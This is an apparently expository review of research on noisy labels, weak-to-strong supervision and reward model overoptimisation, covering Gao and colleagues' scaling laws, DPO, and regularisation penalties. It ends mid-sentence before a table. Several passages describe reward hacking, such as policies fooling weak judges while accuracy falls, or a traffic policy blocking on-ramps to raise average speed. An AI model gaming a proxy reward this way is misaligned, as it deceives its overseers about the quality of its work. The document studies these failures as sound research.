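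If the error rate stays at 30% but the errors always fall on the same items, every label for those items is wrong, whether each has 25 labels or 1,000. J is −1 for these items and 1 for the other 70%, so its average is still 0.4. The two datasets have the same error rate and the same average J, but collecting more labels per item corrects the errors only in the first.

### Correcting for known error rates

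A developer who knows the flip rates ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ can correct for the errors instead of waiting for them to cancel. If 30% of labels are flipped at random, the developer can count each label of 1 as 1.75 and each label of 0 as −0.75. Right items then average 0.7 × 1.75 − 0.3 × 0.75 = 1, and wrong items average 0.3 × 1.75 − 0.7 × 0.75 = 0, as they would with clean labels.

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, extended this trick to any bounded loss, the penalty that a model pays for a bad prediction. Let L(1) be the loss on a prediction if the item is right and L(0) the loss if it is wrong. The corrected losses are

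for a label of 1: [ (1 − ρ⁺) · L(1) − ρ⁻ · L(0) ] / J

for a label of 0: [ (1 − ρ⁻) · L(0) − ρ⁺ · L(1) ] / J

Averaged over the labeller's random errors, each item's corrected loss equals its true loss. But the correction involves dividing by J, and in Natarajan and colleagues' guarantee, the error due to limited data grows in proportion to 1/J. The correction therefore becomes useless as J approaches zero.

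Correction matters most when the two error rates differ. If a labeller never accepts a wrong item but rejects 40% of right ones, J = 0.6, and an item with a 70% chance of being right gets the label 1 only 42% of the time. A classifier that predicts the more likely label will call that item wrong, and will accept an item only if its chance of being right exceeds 0.5/0.6, or 83%. The label errors leave the ranking of items intact but move the cut-off. Natarajan and colleagues prove that reweighting the two kinds of mistake restores it. In this example, misclassifying an item labelled 1 should get a weight of 0.7, and misclassifying one labelled 0 a weight of 0.3. Developers do not need exact error rates, because they can tune the weight on held-out data. On a synthetic dataset with 40% of the labels corrupted, the corrected methods reached over 88% accuracy.

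All of this assumes that an item's chance of a wrong label depends only on whether the item is right or wrong. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) calls this a very special case of label noise, since in general the rate can vary from item to item.

When the rate does vary, each item has its own J, and no single correction is right for all of them. In the dataset where the same 30% of items are always mislabelled, the weights 1.75 and −0.75 give a correct estimate of the share of right items if the errors fall evenly on right and wrong items. But every mislabelled item keeps its wrong label, and a model flexible enough to recognise these items will learn the wrong answer for them.

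A developer cannot find consistent labelling errors by studying the labels alone. If annotators always mark sarcastic reviews as positive, their labels look exactly like accurate answers to a slightly different question, which is whether a review uses positive words. Only outside information, such as trusted labels for some sarcastic reviews, can reveal the error.

### When cleaning the labels hurts

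Dataset builders often collect several labels per item and publish only the majority label. In *How many labelers do you have?*, Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) questioned this practice. The majority label is the same whether the vote was 25–0 or 13–12, so publishing it alone discards information a model could use to learn which items are borderline.

In one mathematical model of labelling, labellers err independently, make more mistakes on borderline items, and all follow the same underlying rule. A classifier learns this rule from either every label or the majority verdict on each item. With m labels per item, the variance of the learned rule shrinks roughly as 1/m when the classifier uses every label, but only as 1/√m when it uses majority verdicts. Ignoring constants, going from one label per item to 25 therefore cuts the variance by a factor of about 25 with every label and about 5 with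 majority verdicts. Majority verdicts also make the classifier overconfident, by a factor that grows as √m, because they present borderline items as certain.

The advantage of using every label depends on modelling the labellers correctly. If some are much more careful than others and the training method ignores this, extra labellers stop improving a classifier trained on all the labels, but one trained on majority verdicts still improves as 1/√m. Cleaning the labels by majority vote is therefore safer for a developer who cannot model how they arose. Estimating each labeller's reliability can recover the faster rate.

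Cheng and colleagues tested the prediction on 108 photographs of two similar species of blue bird, with 39 labels per photograph from online workers. Using every label gave more accurate results and better-calibrated probabilities than using only the majority label for each photograph. However, they measured accuracy against the workers' labels, so the test could not detect a mistake that most of the workers shared. Their theory also excludes such mistakes by assuming that every labeller follows the true rule.

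### Image classifiers trained on mostly wrong labels

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues showed early on, in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), how much random label error a neural network can tolerate. They added randomly labelled images to a fixed set of correctly labelled ones. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they added up to 100 random labels for every clean one. At that maximum, about 11 of every 101 labels were correct, compared with 10.1 expected by chance, yet a small convolutional network still classified 91% of test digits correctly. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs, a larger network reached 85% with ten random labels per clean one. On ImageNet, with five random labels per clean one, the correct class was among the network's top five guesses 70% of the time.

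The same cancellation explains this result. At each step, training averages the adjustments computed from a batch of examples. Adjustments from randomly labelled examples point in all directions and largely cancel, leaving mostly those from correctly labelled examples, which point the same way. Rolnick and colleagues simulated an infinitely large batch and found that accuracy did not fall as they increased the label noise, because the noise made the average adjustment smaller but did not change its direction. In training with ordinary, finite batches, making the batches larger and the steps smaller helped.

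The network still needed more data when the labels were noisier. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, it needed about 2,000 clean labels with ten random labels per clean one, and about 10,000 with fifty. Including the random labels, the total rose from about 22,000 to about 510,000, a 23-fold increase. The equivalent of J here is the share of labels that are certainly clean, which fell from 1/11 to 1/51. The rule that data needs grow as 1/J² therefore predicts a 21-fold increase, which is surprisingly close for a simple theory applied to a neural network.

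Rolnick and colleagues also tested uneven noise, in which wrong labels favoured particular classes, such as the digit most easily confused with the true one. With twenty noisy labels per clean one, the network performed about as well as with uniform noise until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the right one. In all these tests the chance of each wrong label depended only on the true class, not on the individual image, so no group of images was consistently mislabelled. The number of clean labels also stayed fixed, so the results do not mean that a developer can replace clean labels with random ones, and clean labels always gave better results for the same amount of data.

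### Weak-to-strong generalisation

A less capable model's mistakes are much less random than these, since it tends to fail on the same kinds of question. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when such a model labels the training data for a stronger one. They were concerned that people may one day have to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot reliably judge, so they used the weak model to stand in for those people.

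The experiment has three steps. Researchers train a weak model on correct labels and have it label new examples. They fine-tune a strong pretrained model, the student, on those labels. Finally, they fine-tune another copy of the strong model on correct labels, which sets a ceiling. The performance gap recovered is

(student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

In one image experiment, the weak supervisor scored 56.6%, the student 64.2% and the ceiling 74.9%. The student therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, or 41.5%, whereas a student that only copied its supervisor would have recovered none.

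The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. On 22 language classification tasks in areas such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervised it. On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% of the gap when they were close in size to their supervisors, but almost nothing with the weakest supervisors.

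The student did much worse at reward modelling. On the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models, it usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This is the task closest to RLHF, but Burns and colleagues measured only the reward models' accuracy and did not train a policy against them.

Simple changes to training helped on some tasks, but none worked on every task. The most effective was an extra term in the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even where they contradict the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, it raised the median share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Training a series of intermediate models, each labelling data for the next larger one, helped on chess but not on reward modelling.

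In terms of the three meanings of "compensate", students nearly always improved on their supervisors, rarely reached parity with clean labels, and often failed to keep improving. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the true task rose and then fell, often well before it had seen every training example once. Stopping training at peak accuracy would have recovered about 5 more percentage points of the gap on reward modelling and 15 on language tasks. But Burns and colleagues could find the peak only by checking against correct labels, which a developer in the situation they were simulating would not have.

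### Which errors the student copies

Burns and colleagues isolated the effect of error structure by comparing sets of labels that were equally accurate but wrong in different places. In one test, the student and supervisor were simple classifiers built on the same model's internal features, but the supervisor used only some of the features available to the student. The student could therefore reproduce the supervisor's mistakes exactly, and it improved on the supervisor very little. When they replaced those mistakes with random label flips at the same error rate, the student became far more accurate than its labels.

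A third version added random flips to the reproducible mistakes. The student ended up close to the accuracy the supervisor had before the flips. It had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones, as the formula for J predicts.

Burns and colleagues then added the supervisor's label to each prompt, so the student could match its training labels perfectly by copying, and it learned to do so. The share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from about 80% to under 5% with the confidence term.

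In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to fit them. That favours the optimistic position, but it may not carry over to human supervisors. Pretraining text records much of what people believe and get wrong, so human mistakes may be much easier for a capable model to predict than those of a small language model. The results may also look too good because pretraining text already contains human-level answers to the language tasks, so good performance may be easier to bring out on these than on tasks beyond human ability. The image experiment suggests that this is not the whole explanation, because its students had learned from images without any labels.

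### Why a student can beat its supervisor

A student that matched its supervisor on every input would be exactly as accurate, so any gain has to come from inputs where the two disagree. In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed that the student's error can be lower than the supervisor's by at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement. Training on the supervisor's labels reduces that disagreement, so optimising too hard can remove the gain.

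Researchers have proposed several reasons why the mismatch between student and supervisor tends to occur where the supervisor is wrong rather than where it is right. One is early stopping. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) describes a 2025 analysis by Medvedev and colleagues in which a student that stops training early has learned much of the useful signal but not yet all of the supervisor's error. This fits the rise and fall that Burns and colleagues observed.

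A difference in regularisation can have a similar effect. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) studies ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large coefficients. If the supervisor's penalty was too small, it fitted some of the noise in its own training data, and a student with a suitable penalty can smooth that noise away. If the supervisor's penalty was optimal or too large, the student cannot outperform it this way. The student can still outperform an optimally tuned supervisor if its penalty suits the task better, for instance by shrinking irrelevant features more than relevant ones.

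Moniri and Hassani's remaining mechanism is broader pretraining. In their model, each task combines an easy, task-specific component with a hard component shared by many tasks. The supervisor learns only the easy part. The student learns that part from the supervisor's labels and already has the hard part from pretraining. Much of the student's skill therefore comes from pretraining, and the labels mainly indicate which task to perform. Burns and colleagues similarly hoped that supervisors of strong models would only need to draw out what the models already know.

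Zeinalpour and Najafi's own result, from September 2026, does not depend on any of these advantages. Their supervisor and student are linear models of the same size, trained by the same rule until they fit their data exactly, with no penalty and no early stopping. The student can still outperform the supervisor, but only with an intermediate number of labels. With too few labels it learns too little of the signal, and with too many it has enough information to reconstruct the supervisor, including its noise. In some settings, the student outperforms the supervisor in two separate ranges of label counts.

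Additional labels average out random errors that are independent from one label to the next. But a trained supervisor is a fixed function, so additional labels from it describe that function more precisely, including its mistakes. Zeinalpour and Najafi also cite a 2025 study of real language models by Busbridge and colleagues, which examined distillation (training one model on another's outputs). The study found that adding examples labelled by the weaker model eventually drove the gain towards zero, even when the student had far more capacity.

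One response is to stop using the supervisor's outputs as the target. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) points out that a student trained to match a weak model's token probabilities scores best by reproducing the weak model or a target derived from it. The paper instead uses the change that training produced in the weak model to rescale the student's own learning steps. The student can then move in the same direction and continue past the point where the weak model stopped. The paper notes that weak supervision typically recovers only part of the gap across language understanding, reward modelling and reasoning.

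### Shared errors and the need for some clean labels

The remaining explanation is that the student cannot copy some of its supervisor's errors. A supervisor's error has two components, one that the student's features can express and one that they cannot. A linear student trained on enough labels inherits only the first. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) compare two supervisors that each have an average squared error of 5. The student's error is 3 when the larger component is one it cannot express, but 6, worse than the supervisor's, when the larger component is one it can express. Choosing a supervisor by accuracy alone can therefore be a serious mistake.

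Experiments with language models are consistent with this. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same answers beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. The adjustment matters because two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 datasets, students gained more from weak supervision on tasks where they differed more from their supervisors.

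Goel and colleagues also found that as models become more capable, their mistakes become more similar. If that continues, a developer who uses one model to supervise another can expect smaller gains and more shared blind spots. The link between similarity and smaller gains is a correlation, so it does not prove that greater variety would cause larger gains, but the theory of inherited errors predicts such a link.

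Using several supervisors does not by itself solve the problem. When they disagree, at least one must be wrong, but a mistake they all make cannot be detected from their labels. Li and Cai prove that even unlimited unlabelled data does not remove this limitation. They construct two possible worlds in which two supervisors give identical answers to every input and only the correct answers differ. A student trained on the first supervisor's labels has a squared error 1 higher than the supervisor's in one world and 3 lower in the other. Without any correct labels, no procedure can determine whether training on that supervisor's labels will help or harm.

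The amount of clean data needed can be small, though. In Li and Cai's analysis, the number of correct labels required to choose the best mix of supervisors depends on how many ways the resulting students can differ from one another, not on how many features the student has. With five supervisors, there are at most four such differences. The result applies to squared error and to linear learners with fixed settings, so it does not cover the full fine-tuning that Burns and colleagues used. Within those limits, even a small trusted sample is valuable because it provides information that more weak labels cannot.

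## Experiments that optimise a learned reward while measuring the true one

A small trusted sample can help a developer choose between supervisors, but tracking the true reward through a whole training run takes far more trusted judgments. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used paid labellers to provide them. It trained a reward model on human comparisons of summaries, optimised policies against it with KL penalties of different strengths, and had labellers compare the results with the dataset's reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences. Measuring how the point of peak quality shifts with the size of the reward model or the amount of data would mean repeating the experiment dozens of times, which is very expensive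 with human labellers.

### A model in place of the human

Gao and colleagues made the measurement affordable by replacing the people with a model. Their gold reward was a 6-billion-parameter reward model built earlier for InstructGPT. A policy wrote pairs of answers to prompts, and the gold model labelled the better answer in each pair. The researchers held back 10,000 of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning. The gold model scored the policy's outputs throughout, but these scores never influenced the optimisation.

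The gold model always labelled the answer it scored higher as the preferred one, so the labels contained no random errors. Any gap between the proxy and gold scores therefore came from what the proxy had failed to learn. Researchers generally make the gold model much larger than the proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this imitates real human preferences, which are too complex for a finite network to capture.

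One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. The best of 100 was a muddled sentence about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole and scored well on both. Results for single prompts are erratic like this, and a smooth curve appears only in the average over many prompts.

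### Two fitted curves and how to read them

On average, gold reward rose and then fell under both methods. Gao and colleagues plotted it against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and found that two short formulas fitted well:

best-of-n: gold reward = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d · (α − β · log d)

Gold reward is measured in standard deviations, with the starting model's average set to zero. The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method, and this β is not the strength of a KL penalty. For best-of-n, α is the rate at which gold reward first improves with distance, and β determines how soon the improvement stops. As the proofs showed, independent normal noise cannot make gold reward fall, so the researchers attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart effects, in which optimisation moves the outputs away from the kind the proxy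 was trained on.

The best-of-n curve is a parabola that equals zero at d = 0 and at d = α/β. Its peak lies halfway between, at d = α/2β, where the gold reward is α²/4β. Suppose that α = 1 and β = 0.25, values invented for illustration:

| Draws (n) | KL (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
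| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

Stopping too early loses little of the gain here, since six draws, at about half the peak's distance, give roughly three quarters of the maximum. Going slightly past the peak also loses little, because the curve is flat near its top, but at twice the peak's distance the whole gain is gone.

The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1. It then declines more gradually than the best-of-n curve, returning to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak rather than 4 times. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy reward instead of equal KL divergence, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

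A flexible enough formula can fit almost any data already collected, so a successful prediction is stronger evidence than a good fit. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the gold reward well when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. They also extrapolated both curves from low to high KL divergence, but they had already seen the later data when they chose the formula for reinforcement learning. They never found a satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, which is unfortunate because developers normally see only the proxy reward.

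### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models gave higher gold rewards. The fitted constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count, and β shrank as proxies grew. For reinforcement learning, α hardly changed, so nearly all of the benefit came from the smaller β.

In the illustrative case, halving β doubles the peak gold reward from 1 to 2 and moves the peak from 4 nats to 16. Best-of-n would need about 24 million draws per prompt to reach that peak, so a developer using it would run out of computing power long before overoptimising. A better proxy can therefore make overoptimisation irrelevant in practice, even though the gold reward would still fall past the peak.

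More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did barely better than guessing. Gao and colleagues checked whether the small datasets gave the proxies too few training steps. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons reduced the average validation loss only from 0.686 to 0.684, where guessing gives 0.693, while a single pass over 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655. Repeating the same comparisons was therefore no substitute for adding new ones. Larger proxies did not need noticeably less data to cross the threshold, although Gao and colleagues mention that other internal findings contradicted this.

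They also found weak evidence that two proxies with the same validation loss withstand optimisation equally well, whatever mix of size and data produced that loss. Later work gives reason to doubt that accuracy on held-out comparisons is enough to predict how well a proxy withstands optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge pairs of stories, then used these judges to train story-writing policies. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of stories. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, judges that gave only a verdict produced policies with a higher peak gold rating. The two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained, so reasoning itself may not be the cause.

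Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found little evidence for the pessimistic prediction that a more capable policy will find a proxy's weaknesses sooner. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward.

The 2022 result covers only two policy sizes, and newer results are mixed. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on medical questions with a weak model as the grader. A panel of reference judges rejected a growing share of the points that the grader newly awarded, and the share grew at a comparable rate for all three sizes. Raychev and colleagues did find an effect of policy size with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. An 8-billion-parameter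 policy peaked at around step 130 of about 460, a 4-billion-parameter one at around step 320, and smaller ones near the end. With a verdict-only judge of the same size, larger policies achieved higher gold ratings. Whether capability speeds up exploitation therefore seems to depend on the judge. The comparison with the 2022 result is also loose, since training steps are a different measure from KL divergence.

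Gao and colleagues varied the strength of a KL penalty, using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward. It otherwise only made training settle at a lower divergence, which a developer could also achieve by stopping early. The researchers warn that this finding may be particularly sensitive to training settings. Their algorithm also regularises the policy by limiting how far it can move at each step.

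Their formula also gives an estimate of the benefit of replacing the reward model during training. If k fresh reward models each cover an equal part of the distance d, and α and β stay the same in every round, the final gold reward is β · d · log k higher than with a single reward model. The researchers derived this prediction but did not test it, and it must fail for very large k because each round then covers a short distance, where the formula breaks down.

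### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

Many developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on a fixed set of comparisons. The best-known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It comes from rearranging the rule for new probabilities used in the three-output example, where β is the strength of the KL penalty. Solving for the reward gives, up to a constant for each prompt,

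implied reward = β · log(new probability / old probability)

DPO adjusts the policy until these implied rewards agree with the comparisons. Training never uses a separate proxy to score unfamiliar outputs, so one might hope to avoid overoptimisation.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that overoptimisation also occurs in methods such as DPO, which train without a separate reward model. They trained open Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. For each method they tried seven values of β, which sets the strength of the KL penalty. They then measured how often GPT-4 preferred the policies' summaries to those in the dataset. As the KL divergence grew, this win rate rose and then fell. With weak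 penalties, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter policies did best after a quarter of one pass through the data.

The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a parabola in KL divergence. A parabola in d fitted about as well, so the data give no reason to prefer either of these two formulas. The smallest model overoptimised almost at once, while the largest showed little or no overoptimisation under IPO. In these methods the policy is also its own reward model, so a larger policy is also a better proxy, and the result is weak evidence about the effect of policy size alone.

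Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how weakly the comparisons constrain the policy. Suppose that a prompt has three possible answers and that the data contain two comparisons, one preferring the first answer to the second and the other the reverse. The DPO loss is lowest when training leaves the ratio of these two answers' probabilities unchanged. A policy can achieve this by giving them 50% each, or by giving them almost nothing and putting nearly all its probability on the third answer, which nobody judged. Real datasets leave almost every possible answer unjudged, so many policies fit them equally well, including bad ones. Consistent with this, the implied reward's accuracy on the comparisons had little or no relation to the win rate among policies of the same size.

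This experiment is less tightly controlled than the 2022 one, which used the gold model for both labelling and evaluation. Here the labels came from human preferences and the evaluations from GPT-4, so some of the measured fall could reflect differences between human and GPT-4 judgements.

### How much optimisation a dataset can support

Where the peak falls must depend on how much the proxy has learned. Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data but found no clean law for its effect. Aouad and colleagues gave one in September 2026. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K).

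Their mathematical model has a large pool of possible answers, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the pool relevant. The developer receives M comparisons, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or of the prompts to come, while the starting model chooses among relevant answers without knowing their rewards. The average gain over the starting model is then at most

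σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The two quantities inside the minimum come from separate arguments. The policy can gain only by shifting probability towards good answers. A standard inequality from information theory limits the gain from a shift of K nats to K/t + tσ²/2, for every positive t. This limit is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

For the data, the argument rests on counting answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The developer knows nothing about the rest, so choosing an answer outside the comparisons yields only an average reward. The developer can therefore do no better than pick the best of about 2pM relevant answers. On average, the best of N independent normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log N), which gives the second limit, apart from the added 1.

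A simple procedure comes close to the bound. The developer takes about √(2M) answers and compares every pair once, which uses at most M comparisons and reveals the complete ranking. For each prompt, the developer then draws a random group of up to e^K relevant answers from this ranked set and chooses the best, which uses at most K nats. The procedure ranks only about √(2M) answers instead of 2M, but taking a square root only halves the logarithm, so for large M and K the result is within a factor of about √2 of the upper bound. Noisy labels do not change the rate of growth, because the developer can rank each answer by its share of wins.

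This theory predicts that true reward levels off rather than falling beyond the useful KL budget, because the proxy in the proof is the best possible estimate of true reward given the comparisons, and optimising it does no harm on average. Falls in real experiments must come from proxies that make worse use of their data. The theory also relies on the same independence assumption as Marklund and colleagues' main theorem, so only an experiment could show whether the law holds for real reward models.

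Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the gold reward model and Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as proxies. They took 1,000 prompts from a public record of chatbot conversations, generated 600 answers to each, and paired the answers into 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised against each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, using best-of-n or an idealised version of KL-penalised reinforcement learning, and recorded the highest average gold reward reached at any level of optimisation.

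With error-free labels, a straight line in √log M explained 97–99% of the variation in peak gold reward. For the smallest proxy with best-of-n, it explained 99.2%, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. After the researchers added random errors that changed 33.6% of the labels, a straight line in √log M still explained about 95–96%.

There is therefore strong evidence that growth is slow and logarithmic, but weaker evidence for the square root. Plain log M explained 99.0% in the same test and fitted slightly better than √log M when the smallest proxy was trained on noisy labels. The two functions have nearly the same shape over this range of data, although √log M fitted better for the larger proxies when the labels were error-free.

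The researchers also increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the proxy with the least data was trained on only two prompts. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the greater variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons. They also used the gold model to locate each peak, so the results show what a developer could achieve by stopping at exactly the right moment.

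### The price of further comparisons

In this model, the gain from optimising the true reward directly would keep growing as √K. With a proxy, the gain stops growing once K exceeds roughly log M. More data can compensate for the proxy's error, but to keep up with the true reward as K rises, the number of comparisons, M, has to grow like e^K. Each additional nat of useful optimisation therefore multiplies the comparisons required by at least 2.7.

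For *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) paid crowdworkers about $3,000 to compare 10,000 pairs of answers. At that rate, 100,000 comparisons would cost $30,000. If the gain is proportional to √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, they would raise it by 12%. A million would cost $300,000 and add another 10%, and ten million would cost $3 million and add another 8%. Doubling the gain would require raising M to its fourth power, from 10,000 comparisons to ten thousand trillion. The fitted lines include a constant, so the exact percentages vary, but each tenfold increase in data still raises the gain by less than the one before.

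In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, doubling the training data raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. With either method, each further gain of roughly the same size requires another doubling.

These results support the optimistic view that optimising a learned reward can improve the true one, but count against the view that it can match optimising the true reward directly. A dataset of ordinary size already gives a useful gain, but the remaining gap becomes harder to close as the developer applies more optimisation.

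### When the gold model is wrong

A gold model only stands in for people, and Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their study. They measured the gap between the proxy model and the gold model's labels, but not the gap between those labels and what people want. They also warn that different reward models may make correlated mistakes. If both models overrate an output, the experiment counts it as an improvement, so the measured curve peaks too late and too high. More comparisons cannot fix this, just as more labels from a weak supervisor cannot remove its mistakes.

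Raychev and colleagues ran into this difficulty with their gold judge, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on Reddit votes on stories. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. The gold judge gave verdicts without reasoning, and it rated the policies trained by verdict-only judges higher. A larger Qwen3 model that was not used in the training preferred those policies' stories in only 42 of 80 comparisons. This may be because the gold judge and the verdict-only judges share preferences inherited from their original models, an explanation the researchers raised but did not test. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy's highest-rated checkpoint began with the same line.

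Changing the judge may affect the ranking of training methods less than it affects their scores. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares policies trained by five methods on a summarisation task. The best method's policies won 60.0% of comparisons according to the gold model and 43.7% according to Google's Gemma 3, but both judges ranked the five methods in the same order.

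The choice of stand-in can also hide overoptimisation completely. Dubois and colleagues trained and evaluated policies with three sources of preferences. Win rates rose and then fell with human labels, and also with 13 simulated annotators whose training labels the researchers flipped 25% of the time. With a single GPT-4 annotator they saw no fall, even though GPT-4 agreed with the human majority about as often as another person did. A developer relying on that annotator would have concluded that optimisation could safely continue for much longer than it could. The researchers suspect that inconsistent human labels degrade the reward model. That may contribute, but overoptimisation can happen without inconsistency, since the labels in the 2022 experiments were perfectly consistent.

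Tasks with checkable answers avoid the problem because the true reward can be measured without a model. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) trained small policies on school mathematics problems, rewarding them when a language model without the answer key judged their answers correct. With the weakest Qwen2.5 judge, the share of a 0.5-billion-parameter policy's answers that the judge accepted rose from 68% to nearly 100%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 9%. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, acceptance rose from 47% to 58% and accuracy ended where it began. Across 12 combinations of policy and judge, average accuracy never rose by more than 4 percentage points. In a control run that used true correctness as the reward, the 0.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy neither clearly improved nor collapsed, and a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's rose by 5.4 points.

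## Experiments with regularisation, ensembles, larger models and stronger judges

A developer who finds a policy exploiting a weak judge can keep the policy closer to its starting point, combine several reward signals, use larger models or use a stronger judge. Researchers have tried all four while measuring the true reward or a strong proxy for it.

### Penalties on distance from the starting model

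Under a KL penalty of strength β, an output that training has made 1,000 times more likely incurs a penalty of 6.9β each time it appears, and one made a million times more likely incurs only twice as much. Because the penalty rises so slowly, a modest gain in proxy reward can outweigh it even for outputs that were very rare before training. Kwa and colleagues' heavy-tail theorem covers the extreme case, and Gao and colleagues found that the penalty added little benefit beyond that of early stopping.

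A chi-squared penalty charges for the ratio of new to old probability instead of its logarithm:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · ( π(y) / π₀(y) − 1 )

Making an output 1,000 times more likely incurs a chi-squared penalty of 999 units, compared with 6.9 for KL. In the three-output example, where the proxy slightly overrates the bad answer C, the best chi-squared penalty gives a true quality of 0.88, against 0.86 for the best KL penalty. The bigger benefit is that developers have more room for error when setting the penalty's strength. The chi-squared penalty can be about 50 times weaker than its best value before quality drops below its starting level, while the KL penalty can be only about four times weaker. If the penalty is weak enough, the policy still ends up producing almost only C.

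*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) explains why distance from the starting policy matters. Designers pick a proxy because it tracks the true goal under familiar behaviour. In a traffic simulation, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes only as long as cars drive roughly as people do. A policy that maximises average speed parks its cars on the on-ramps, so the motorway flows freely while everyone behind them waits indefinitely.

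They turn this observation into a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the starting policy, and measure gains in standard deviations under that policy. Then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · [ gain in proxy reward − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ]

In the three-output example, r is 0.88. A policy that gives the good answer A 95.5% of the time and C 4.5% of the time gains 0.98 standard deviations of proxy reward. The formula subtracts 0.47 and divides by 0.88, which guarantees a quality of at least 0.83. The policy's actual quality is 0.88. For a policy that always gives C, the proxy gain is 1.25 but the formula subtracts 3.35, so there is no guarantee.

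To use the formula, a developer needs true judgments only for the starting model's outputs, which takes much less work than judging outputs throughout training. But a small sample can be misleading. A sample of fifty outputs has a 36% chance of not including C, in which case the estimated correlation between proxy and true quality would be 1 and the formula would set the penalty to zero.

In tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues penalise a policy for departing from the starting policy in the situations it reaches as well as in the actions it takes. In their example of a simulated diabetes patient, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step takes nearly the same actions as the starting policy, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Nobody can calculate this penalty exactly, so they train a second network to distinguish the situations the two policies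 reach and estimate the penalty from its output.

They tested the penalties in five environments. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with traffic and glucose rewards in thousands. Higher is better throughout.

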